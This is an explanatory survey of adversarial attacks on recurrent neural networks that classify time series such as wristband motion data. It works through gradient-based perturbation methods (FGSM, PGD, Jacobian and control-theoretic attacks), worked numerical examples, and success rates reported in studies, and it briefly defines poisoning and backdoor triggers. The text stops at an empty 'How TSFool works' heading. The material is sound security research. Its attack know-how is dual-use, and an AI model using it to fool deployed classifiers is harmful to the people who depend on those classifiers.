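# Inference-time adversarial attacks on recurrent neural networks for time series classification

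## What is an inference-time attack on a recurrent time series classifier?

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, usually at regular intervals, such as the readings of a motion sensor, the voltage of a heartbeat, or the brightness of a star. Time series classification assigns one label to a whole sequence. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (Pagliaro and Anzalone, 2026) lists it among the field's common tasks, along with forecasting and anomaly detection. A recurrent neural network (RNN) classifies a sequence by processing it one step at a time and carrying forward a summary of the earlier steps. Inference is the stage at which a trained network labels new data. In an inference-time attack, the attacker changes the input signal, usually slightly, so that the network labels it incorrectly, but does not change the network itself.

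Our example is a wristband that tells walking from sitting. Its accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, software cuts the stream into short windows, and a classifier labels each window "walking" or "sitting". A window is a table $X$ with $T$ rows, one per time step, and $D$ columns, one per channel. We write $x_t$ for row $t$. In *From Compression to Deployment*, Kızılateş (2026) ran a recurrent activity classifier on very small chips with $T = 128$ and $D = 3$, which are realistic sizes for our example. At 50 readings per second, such a window covers 2.56 seconds of movement and contains 384 numbers. The data in that study came from phones that 30 people wore at the waist and cover six activities, but a window from a wristband has the same form.

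### How a recurrent network arrives at a label

At each step the network combines the new reading with what it has stored so far:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state, the network's only record of the past. The function $g$ and its weights are the same at every step. In the simplest version,

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$, and tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. Everything the network retains from the first reading has to pass through $U$ and tanh again at each later step. Over long sequences the training signal from early readings therefore tends to fade away or blow up.

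The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, eases this problem with a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates. In the notation of *Poolformer* (2025), with $t$ for the time step:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
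$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ returns values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a gate scales each entry of a vector separately. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state to show in $h_t$. The plus sign in the fifth line matters most because it gives the old cell state a direct path to the new one. Along that path, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out, the old cell state is multiplied only by the forget gate, not by a full matrix. If the gate stays near 1, a trace of the first reading, including any change an attacker made to it, can last to the end of the window.

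The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014, is a lighter relative. It drops the separate cell state and lets one update gate $z_t$ do the work of the forget and input gates, while a reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the past enters the candidate:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$\hat{h}_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$
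$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \hat{h}_t$$

For three channels and a hidden state of 16 entries, an LSTM layer has 1,280 parameters and a GRU layer 960.

After the last reading, the network turns its states into one label. Many classifiers use only the final state $h_T$. Others average the states from all the steps, as did the LSTM attacked in an early study of the subject, *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016). An output layer then converts the resulting vector into one probability per class, and the label $f(X)$ is the class with the highest probability. The prediction can take many readings to settle. When Kızılateş fed 100 test windows of 128 readings each to a compact gated network one reading at a time, the prediction settled after a median of 74 readings, or about 1.5 seconds, and after 125 in the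 worst case.

Recurrent classifiers no longer lead the field, but many are still in use. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, surveyed 132 papers and describe a shift from recurrent and convolutional networks (the latter slide short filters along the signal) to foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Most of these are Transformers, networks that compare all time steps directly, and Doddaiah (2025), in *Foundation Models for Time Series*, calls them a dominant paradigm. On 30 multivariate datasets, Saadatmand, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification*, measured average errors of 34.4% for a GRU, 40.4% for an LSTM and 28.3% for their own state-space model, which replaces the gates with a simpler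 linear recurrence. The GRU did better on a second, larger benchmark, where it ranked sixth of 15 methods and beat every pure Transformer and convolutional network on audio. In wearables, the recurrent layer is often part of a hybrid, and *Dynamic-Attentive Selective Mamba with Group-Aware Convolution* describes a convolutional front end with a recurrent head as the dominant design. A systematic review, *Fall Detection in Elderly People*, found that convolutional networks and LSTMs were the most common deep models for fall detection. Results on tiny chips are mixed. Kızılateş fitted a recurrent classifier into 566 bytes of weights and ran it in real time. Saha (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Models for TinyML*, tested a much larger stacked LSTM, which took about two seconds per window and was less accurate than a convolutional network that took 28 milliseconds.

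### The adversarial example as an optimisation problem

Suppose the classifier correctly labels a window $X$ "walking". The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a table of the same shape, to add to it. One way to pose the problem is to ask for the smallest change that alters the label:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(X + \delta) \neq f(X)$$

The bars stand for some measure of size. Papernot and colleagues carried this definition over to recurrent networks from earlier work on networks without recurrence. The other way fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and asks for the most damage within it:

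$$\max_{\delta} \; \ell(X + \delta, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\ell$ is the training loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the true label. The first version gives a distance for every window. The second shows whether the worst change the attacker finds within one chosen budget flips the label.

Both versions assume that $\delta$ does not change the correct label. The wearer was walking, and a small $\delta$ should leave a signal that still looks like walking when plotted. With a large enough $\delta$, the attacker could replace the signal with a recording of someone sitting, and the label "sitting" would then be correct.

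An attacker cannot count on solving either problem exactly, because the loss of a deep network is not convex. A search can stop at a point where every small step makes the result worse, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Practical attacks therefore only approximate the solution. A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists within the budget, but a failed attack does not rule one out, since the search may simply have been poor.

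### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures are in common use, and on a signal each has a plain physical reading. The $L_0$ norm counts how many of the 384 readings change at all. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so its square is the total energy of the added signal. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single reading. They can rank the same perturbations quite differently (g is the acceleration due to Earth's gravity):

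| Change to the window | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading shifts by 0.1 g | 384 | 1.96 g | 0.1 g |
| One reading jumps by 1.96 g | 1 | 1.96 g | 1.96 g |
| All three channels jump by 0.5 g at one time step | 3 | 0.87 g | 0.5 g |

An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 g allows only the first change, while an $L_0$ budget of three readings allows only the other two. Some studies count changed time steps instead of single readings, as Papernot and colleagues suggest for sequences. Under that measure, the third change has size one.

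None of these numbers directly measures whether a person would notice the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a study of image classifiers, uses all three and acknowledges that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Changes may be easier to see in signals than in photographs. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel of a photograph and a single reading of a heartbeat recording by the same 37.72% in the $L_\infty$ norm. The changed pixel was hard to spot, but the changed heartbeat reading was plainly visible. They offer the pair only as an illustration, but it is a good reason not to reuse perturbation budgets from images.

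What a budget allows also depends on how the data are scaled. If a classifier reads raw accelerations in g, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the $L_\infty$ norm lets each reading change by up to 0.1 g. If the software first maps a sensor range of −2 g to +2 g onto the interval from 0 to 1, the same $\varepsilon$ allows 0.4 g. Many pipelines instead standardise each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A walking window with a standard deviation of 0.3 g then allows 0.03 g, and a sitting window with a standard deviation of 0.01 g allows 0.001 g. The largest of these limits is 400 times the smallest. The attack library *Foolbox* (2017) accounts for scale by dividing every change by the range of allowed values. That works well for pixels, which run from 0 to 255, but many sensor signals have no agreed limits.

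### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how the loss responds to each reading, which in a recurrent network also requires unrolling the recurrence. Such access can be realistic. Kızılateş, for example, published the code, the trained models and the exported weights, so anyone can download that classifier before attacking it. An attacker with grey-box access knows part of the model, such as the architecture, but not the weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, which may be probabilities or just the label. Wang and colleagues sort black-box methods into two groups. Some query the victim model repeatedly and search along the boundary between two labels. Others are transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, computes a perturbation against it, and tries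 the result on the victim.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. These goals are the same for the wristband because it has only two labels. The phone data has six activities, so the targeted goal is stricter. Turning "walking" into "lying down" satisfies both goals, but turning it into any of the other four activities satisfies only the untargeted one. One untargeted strategy is to run a targeted attack for every wrong label and keep the result closest to the original series.

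Poisoning and backdoor attacks also produce wrong labels, but they do so by interfering with what the network learns in training. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by adding walking windows labelled "sitting", and the network learns the mistake. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes the network learn a hidden trigger. Training windows that contain a certain pattern of taps might all be labelled "sitting", and afterwards anyone who taps the pattern gets that label while the classifier behaves normally for everyone else. Backdoors are easy to confuse with the attacks described here because the trigger appears at inference, but it works only because someone tampered with the model beforehand. Papernot and colleagues make the same distinction, since their manipulations act on a model already in service and change neither the training process nor its data.

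### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. For $N$ attempts on windows $X_1, \dots, X_N$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the untargeted rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(X_i + \delta_i) \neq y_i \right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f(X_i + \delta_i) = t_i$, with $t_i$ the label the attacker wants.

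The success rate depends on which inputs are counted in $N$. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test windows correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 450 of those 900 while the other 100 stay wrong. The success rate is 50% over the 900 windows that were originally right. Over all 1,000, 55% of the labels are wrong, but that includes 100 errors the model made without the attack. Studies differ in which figure they report, and many instead give adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still labels correctly, which is 45% here.

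The success rate also needs to be reported with how much the attack was allowed to change the input. Papernot and colleagues reached 100% on the 2,000 film reviews used to train their LSTM, with a procedure that kept replacing words until the label changed. A perfect score is not very surprising when the number of replacements has no limit. The average number of replacements, about nine words in a review of 71, is more informative.

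## How is a perturbation computed through the recurrence?

White-box attacks start from the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each reading changes. A reading affects the label only through the hidden states that follow it, so the attacker has to trace the gradient back through all of them.

### Unrolling the network

Drawn as a diagram, a recurrent network contains a loop, because the hidden state goes back into the function that produced it. The chain rule, which multiplies derivatives along each path from an input to the output, does not apply directly to a graph with loops. Papernot and colleagues removed the loop by unrolling the network into one copy of the function per time step. For three steps this gives

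$$h_3 = g(g(g(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3).$$

Unrolling a recurrent network over a window of 128 readings gives a network 128 layers deep that produces the same labels. Developers already train recurrent networks in this unrolled form through backpropagation through time, holding the data fixed and differentiating with respect to the weights. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the readings.

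For a classifier that uses only the final state, the gradient for step $t$ is a product:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_T} \cdot \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The factors in the middle are matrices of derivatives, called Jacobians, that carry a small change in one state to the next. In the simple tanh network they are

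$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_i^2)\, U, \qquad \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_t^2)\, W,$$

where $1 - h^2$ is the slope of tanh. Neighbouring steps share most of their factors, so one backward pass from $h_T$ to $h_1$ gives the gradients for all 384 numbers in the wristband window. If the classifier averages its states, as the film-review LSTM did, each state also has a direct path to the output, and an early reading no longer depends entirely on the long product.

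### From gradient to perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers, but the formula is the same for a window $X$:

$$X' = X + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X \ell(X, y))$$

The attack moves every reading by exactly $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the readings, this would be the best possible attack within an $L_\infty$ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work on LSTMs too, because LSTMs were designed to behave very linearly so that they would be easy to train.

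Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$X^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left( X^k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X \ell(X^k, y)) \right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any reading that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. Each iteration needs a new forward and backward pass through the whole sequence, because the states, and with them the slopes of tanh, have changed. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the gradient of the loss for the desired label instead. PGD's reputation as a strong attack rests largely on image networks: when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses came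 out very close together. That does not guarantee the same on a recurrent network.

Jacobian-based attacks suit an $L_0$ budget. Let $z$ be the network's score for the current label, and compute its derivative with respect to each reading $x_{t,d}$ (step $t$, channel $d$). The attacker picks the reading with the largest derivative in absolute value, changes it by a step $\theta$,

$$x_{t,d} \leftarrow x_{t,d} - \theta \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{t,d}}\right),$$

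and repeats until the label changes. With two labels this is enough, as Papernot and colleagues note, because lowering one probability raises the other. With more labels, the attacker also has to consider which other score the change raises. They differentiated the raw scores (logits) rather than the probabilities, because the gradients are more stable.

### A three-step example

Take a network with a single hidden unit, a single channel and three readings:

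$$h_t = \tanh(0.8\, h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0, \qquad x = (0.3, -0.1, 0.1)$$

The label is positive if $h_3$ is above 0. Running the network forward gives $h_1 = 0.291$, $h_2 = 0.132$ and $h_3 = 0.203$, so the label is positive. The backward pass starts at the last reading:

$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_3} = 1 - 0.203^2 \approx 0.96$$
$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_2} = 0.96 \times 0.8 \times (1 - 0.132^2) \approx 0.75$$
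$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_1} = 0.75 \times 0.8 \times (1 - 0.291^2) \approx 0.55$$

All three are positive, so an attacker who wants a lower $h_3$ should lower every reading. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ does so:

| Step | Reading | State | Gradient | Changed reading | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.291 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.197 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.132 | 0.75 | −0.2 | −0.042 |
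| 3 | 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.96 | 0.0 | −0.034 |

The final state falls below zero and the label flips. The drop estimated from the gradients was 0.1 × (0.55 + 0.75 + 0.96), or about 0.226, and the actual drop was 0.237.

Lowering only the last reading by 0.1 leaves $h_3$ at 0.105, still positive, even though that reading has the largest gradient. Lowering any two of the three readings by 0.1 doesn't flip the label either. To flip it through the last reading alone, the attacker would have to change that reading by about 0.21, more than twice the budget. The hidden state adds up changes that are each too small to flip the label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the same effect in linear models, where no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$ but the change in the output grows with the number of inputs.

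Wherever the attacker starts, $h_3$ rises with every reading, so the best attack is to lower all of them by the full budget. FGSM already does this, so PGD could not improve on it here. In larger networks, whether the attacker should raise or lower one reading can depend on how the others have changed.

In this toy network, each step passes on at most 80% of the change in the previous state and adds at most $\varepsilon$, so the total change in the state never exceeds $5\varepsilon$, however long the window is. This limits how much easier a longer window can make the network to fool.

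### How far back the gradient reaches

On the direct path between an LSTM's cell states, forget gates that stay at 0.9 leave $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of the signal after 50 steps, while gates of 0.99 leave about 60%. Between the first and last readings of a 128-step window, gates of 0.9 leave less than two millionths of the signal, and gates of 0.99 leave about 28%. These figures exclude indirect effects, since a changed reading also changes the hidden state and, through it, the later gates.

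*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows when such products shrink. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so if the norm of the recurrent matrix $U$ is below 1, every factor shrinks the signal and the product falls exponentially with distance, which is called the vanishing gradient. The gradient can explode only if the norm is above 1, though a norm above 1 does not guarantee it. With the sigmoid instead of tanh, the threshold is 4, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4.

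Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on LSTMs in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. To study how to explain a network's decisions, they computed the same input gradients that an attacker uses. Their artificial series had 100 steps and 100 channels of random noise, and the class depended on whether they had raised or lowered a block of values. When the block lay in the first 30 steps, the LSTM's accuracy was 53.4%, close to guessing. Its early gradients were small because it had not learned to use the early readings, so an attacker would have gained little by changing them.

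The result for a block in the middle, between steps 30 and 70, is more of a problem for attackers. The LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, so it must have used those steps, yet the overlap between its largest gradients and the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The state had probably settled firmly into one of two positions by the end, so a slight change to the block had no effect but a larger one would have. Pascanu and colleagues similarly describe vanishing gradients as occurring when the state converges to the same point from anywhere nearby. A gradient measures only the effect of slight changes, so it can miss a larger change that would alter the classification and is still well within the budget.

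Recurrence is only part of the cause. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the experiment with a training procedure designed to produce more informative gradients, and the LSTM's gradients then identified the important values wherever they were in the series. An attacker can therefore get gradients of very different quality from two LSTMs that have the same architecture but were trained differently.

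The norm also affects how the perturbation is spread over time. The $L_\infty$ versions of FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so each step changes an early reading with a tiny gradient as much as a late reading with a large one. In an $L_2$ attack, the change is usually proportional to the gradient, so most of the perturbation falls on the last readings.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

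Exploding gradients cause problems even for attacks that ignore the gradient's size. Pascanu and colleagues describe a training loss with steep walls, where a tiny change in the weights sends the state towards a different resting point, and a change in the readings can have the same effect. Near such a wall, the gradient is accurate only over a very short distance, so a single step of size $\varepsilon$ may fail to increase the loss. PGD works better there if its steps are small.

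A gate is saturated when its value is close to 0 or 1. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$, which is 0.25 when the gate is half open but only about 0.01 at 0.99. The gradient can therefore understate the attacker's influence on the gate, since a larger change might still close it. The output layer can saturate too. If the network gives the true label a probability of 99.99%, the gradient of the loss is very small, and rounding may turn it into exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM would leave the reading unchanged. Using the gradient of the raw scores instead avoids the problem at the output layer but not at the gates.

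Gradient masking is the general name for gradients that are of no use to an attacker although harmful inputs exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied it in defended image classifiers. One of the causes they identify is repeated computation, which behaves like an extremely deep network once unrolled. They also list warning signs:

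- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one
- an attack without gradients does better than one with them
- a much larger budget brings no more successes
- random search finds harmful inputs that gradient attacks miss

An LSTM in a recent comparison shows the first of these signs clearly. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, attacked classifiers on three two-class datasets, with budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. They compared FGSM, a ten-step iterative version of it, and a separate "generator" network that they had trained to produce perturbations. These are the shares of labels that changed when the victim was an LSTM (for the generator, the best result among several designs):

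| Dataset | Length of series | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 144 | 36.1% | 11.3% | 67.4% |
| GunPoint | 150 | 53.3% | 82.0% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | 235 | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% |

On PowerCons, the iterative attack did worse than the single step, and the generator changed six times as many labels. The iterative attack missed most of the harmful changes, so the LSTM would have looked robust if Baronov and colleagues had run only that attack. The same attack changed 88.7% of a convolutional network's labels on PowerCons and worked well on the longer Strawberry series, so neither the data nor the series length explains the failure. Misleading gradients in this LSTM are a plausible cause, as is a poorly chosen step size.

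### Does recurrence prevent differentiation?

Papernot and colleagues note that the cycles in a recurrent network prevent direct use of the chain rule, and they solve this problem by unrolling the network. They also state that FGSM works on recurrent networks as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous, as sensor readings are. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite this work when they justify their TSFool attack partly by arguing that the network's cyclical computation "prevents direct model differentiation", so that most of the gradient information is not directly available.

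Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They ran standard gradient attacks on their LSTMs using an ordinary attack library and PyTorch, which unrolls the network automatically by recording the operations at every step. Averaged over ten datasets, FGSM succeeded on 72% of series and PGD on 77%. Both attacks need gradients, and for continuous inputs unrolling gives the exact derivative, up to rounding.

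Wang and colleagues also argue, as a fallback, that unrolling is inefficient and scales poorly to long series. This is partly right, but the problem is smaller than it may seem. The backward pass uses stored values from every step, so memory grows in proportion to the length of the series. An LSTM with 16 hidden entries stores 96 numbers per step (three gates, a candidate, a cell state and a hidden state), or about 12,000 for the wristband window. A full hour at 50 readings per second would take about 17 million numbers, or 70 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Time is the tighter limit, because the computer must process the steps in order and PGD repeats the whole process at every iteration. Even so, in their own timings FGSM was faster than TSFool (0.0018 seconds per series against 0.023), though PGD was slower (0.13 seconds).

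Some pipelines contain steps without a useful derivative, such as rounding readings to whole numbers or comparing them with a threshold. These steps cause the same difficulty whatever kind of network follows them. Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker can get around it by running the step normally in the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

### The network as a dynamical system

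Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, approach the problem through control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. The hidden state moves through space as readings arrive, and for each label there is a region where it should end up. The perturbation acts as a control input with which the attacker steers the state into the wrong region. For their analysis, they treat time as continuous:

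$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h, x + \delta)$$

Let $V(h)$ be a score that rises as the state moves away from the region of the correct label. At each moment, the attacker chooses the perturbation that raises $V$ fastest:

$$\delta(t) = \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( (\nabla_h V)^\top \nabla_x f \right)^\top$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The rule uses only the current reading and the current state, so it requires no backward pass and the attacker can apply it while the signal is still arriving. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the series, as does that of a single backward pass, so its advantages are that it uses less memory and doesn't require future readings.

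The rule is greedy, which can make the attack weaker. In the worked example it gives the same perturbation as FGSM, but the two differ if the recurrent weight is −0.8 instead of 0.8, so that $h_3$ starts at 0.343. The greedy rule still lowers every reading, because that lowers the state at each step, and it brings $h_3$ down to 0.268. With the negative weight, however, a lower $h_2$ raises $h_3$. FGSM accounts for this effect, so it raises the second reading instead and brings $h_3$ down to 0.125. Neither attack flips the label, but FGSM comes much closer.

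An attacker who has the whole signal can plan ahead by solving an optimal control problem:

$$\min_{\delta} \; -V(h(T)) + \int_0^T \delta(s)^\top R \, \delta(s) \, ds$$

The first term favors a final state far from the correct region, and the second penalizes large perturbations, with $R$ setting the weight of the penalty. Deka and colleagues kept the perturbation within a limit of 0.15 by passing it through a tanh. They compared the result with the greedy rule on one sine wave, which a GRU with two hidden units had to classify by its period. Both perturbations changed direction at about the same times, and both made the GRU choose the wrong label with more than 94% confidence. A test on one signal and such a small GRU is too limited to show that the greedy rule is usually as effective.

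Deka and colleagues also looked for conditions under which an attack must exist. They write $e$ for the gap between the perturbed and the original state, and split its growth into two parts:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = A e + B \delta$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the gap between the two states changes by itself, and $B$ describes how the perturbation affects it. The theorem covers networks in which $A$ always widens the gap, even after the attacker stops. Formally, the matrix measure of $-A$ must be negative. In such a network, some perturbation makes the two states move steadily apart.

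The condition is too demanding to settle much. For a single tanh unit with recurrent weight $U$, input weight $W$ and bias $b$, it requires

$$\cosh^2(U h + W x + b) < U$$

for every state $h$ between −1 and 1. No such unit exists. At either $h = 1$ or $h = -1$, the number in brackets is at least as large as $U$ in absolute value, and $\cosh^2(U)$ is at least $1 + U^2$, which is always greater than $U$. Two states confined to the same interval cannot move apart forever, so the condition can hold only in part of the state space or for a limited time. Nor is it necessary for an attack. The unit in the worked example, with $U = 0.8$, violates it at every state, and FGSM still flipped the label. The theorem also concerns distances between states, not labels, and it does not say whether a given budget is large enough.

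A simpler bound in the same paper, more useful to a designer, limits how far apart a perturbation can push the two states. This bound grows exponentially with the network's sensitivity to its own previous state, but only linearly with its sensitivity to the input. Reducing the recurrent weights should therefore improve robustness more than reducing the input weights, though the network will also remember less.

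Deka and colleagues tested the greedy rule and two variants that calculate the perturbation more precisely. The greedy rule was the fastest because it needs only one Jacobian per step. They also attacked a simple tanh network that reads images of handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 61% when each pixel could change by 0.05, to 30% at 0.1, and to 10% at 0.3, which is no better than guessing.

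The test closest to the wristband used a GRU with 50 hidden entries, which recognised six activities from nine channels of motion data with 93.4% accuracy. The attack could change each value by up to 0.15, and the test used 300 windows that the GRU had classified correctly. Untargeted attacks succeeded on all the sitting and standing windows, on between 85% and 88.7% of the windows for each of the three kinds of walking, and on only 21% of the lying-down windows. The rate for lying down was probably low because lying down turns the sensor relative to gravity, which shifts its readings by much more than the attack was allowed to.

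The targeted results follow the same pattern. The attack turned standing into sitting every time and sitting into standing in 98% of cases, but the GRU mistook 18.5% of sitting windows for standing even without an attack. The attack turned standing into walking in 77% of cases. It turned only one of the other five activities, walking upstairs, into lying down, and did so in 6% of cases.

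## How often do attackers with full access succeed?

Using the same perturbation budget against the same GRU, Deka and colleagues fooled the network on every sitting window but on only 21% of the lying-down windows. Success rates vary at least as much between studies, because the attacked models differ in accuracy, attackers are allowed to change the signal by different amounts, and researchers count successes differently. Some of the best-known success rates for time series do not come from recurrent networks.

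### Film reviews and speech

Papernot and colleagues trained their LSTM to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It received each word as a list of 128 numbers, and the gradient showed whether to raise or lower each number. An attacker cannot change a word slightly, however, because most combinations of numbers do not correspond to any word. The researchers therefore searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose numbers differed from the original word's most nearly in those directions. They put it into the review and moved on to another word if the label had not changed. In a review that began "I wouldn't rent this one", replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough to change the label.

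This procedure fooled the LSTM on every training review by changing about nine words in each. Before the attack, the LSTM labelled every training review correctly, but only 78.21% of 500 test reviews. The 100% success rate was therefore measured on an overfitted network's own training data. A real attacker would submit a new review, and Papernot and colleagues give no success rate for that case. Fooling the LSTM on new reviews could well be easier, because networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data.

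Their other experiment is closer to sensor data because it used sequences of real numbers. A small tanh network read ten steps of five values each and produced three output values at every step. The 100 training pairs were artificial, with each output step depending on the input one or two steps earlier. The attackers succeeded in changing one output value at step 5 and another at step 8 by making large changes to just two input values, at steps 4 and 6. This is a single plotted example with no success rate, and the network predicted a sequence, not a label.

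Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that transcribes speech. They chose the whole phrase that the network should transcribe, which is a stricter goal than causing a wrong label. The best earlier targeted attack on speech recognition could only produce phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech transcribe a piece of music as words, or hide speech by making the network transcribe it as silence.

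The attack adds noise to the recording and uses the model's gradients to adjust the noise until the transcript matches the chosen phrase. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) describes a later use of the same attack and gives the size of the noise in decibels relative to the recording. At −20 decibels, the noise has a tenth of the recording's amplitude, and at −40 decibels a hundredth. Unlike a fixed $\varepsilon$, this measure adjusts for how loud the recording is. The attack shows that recurrence does not protect a network that reads a real-valued signal. It is a poor guide to success rates on a wristband, though, because a few seconds of speech contain tens of thousands of values the attacker can change, compared with 384 in our window.

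### Much-cited studies without a recurrent victim

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, used FGSM and its iterative version to attack a residual network with nine convolutional layers on 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM reduced the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average and the iterative attack by 56.89%. The same perturbed series reduced a second network's accuracy by 38.2% and 42.8%, respectively. The second network was also convolutional, and the study included no recurrent networks.

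Two of its observations may still be useful here. On recordings of engine noise, FGSM stopped working at larger budgets, while the iterative attack brought accuracy down to almost zero, so a bigger single step is not always a stronger attack. Short series were also harder to attack, and the shortest, with 24 readings, needed a budget of 0.3 or more. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer readings to change. In a recurrent network that gradually forgets, the attacker's advantage from a longer series should level off, as it did in the three-step example.

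Karim, Majumdar and Darabi also left recurrent networks out of *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019). They attacked a convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a series the label of the most similar training series after stretching the two to match. The substitute models they trained for some of the attacks were also convolutional. To create the attacks, a generator network takes the series and its gradient and outputs a perturbed version.

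They report numbers of successful inputs on 42 datasets, not rates. With full access to the convolutional network, for example, they found 796 successful inputs on the engine-noise data. They counted only series that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, which keeps its ordinary mistakes out of the total. The numbers depend heavily on which label the attacker wants. On one dataset, the same attack produced one successful input when the target was the first class and 37 when it was the second.

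A later attack, *SWAP* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), has the same limitation. It was tested only on InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, although nothing in the method requires a convolutional network. SWAP tries to change the classifier's output as little as possible. It takes the combined probability of the two most likely labels, assigns 48% of it to the current label and 52% to the runner-up, and then searches for a perturbation that produces this output. On the 2018 version of the UCR archive, it succeeded on 53.39% of series, compared with 45.17% for FGSM, and made smaller changes. The paper also describes an earlier attack on a Korean satellite's anomaly detector, which was built around a convolutional LSTM. In that attack, small FGSM and PGD perturbations made the detector flag every input as anomalous.

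### How TSFool works

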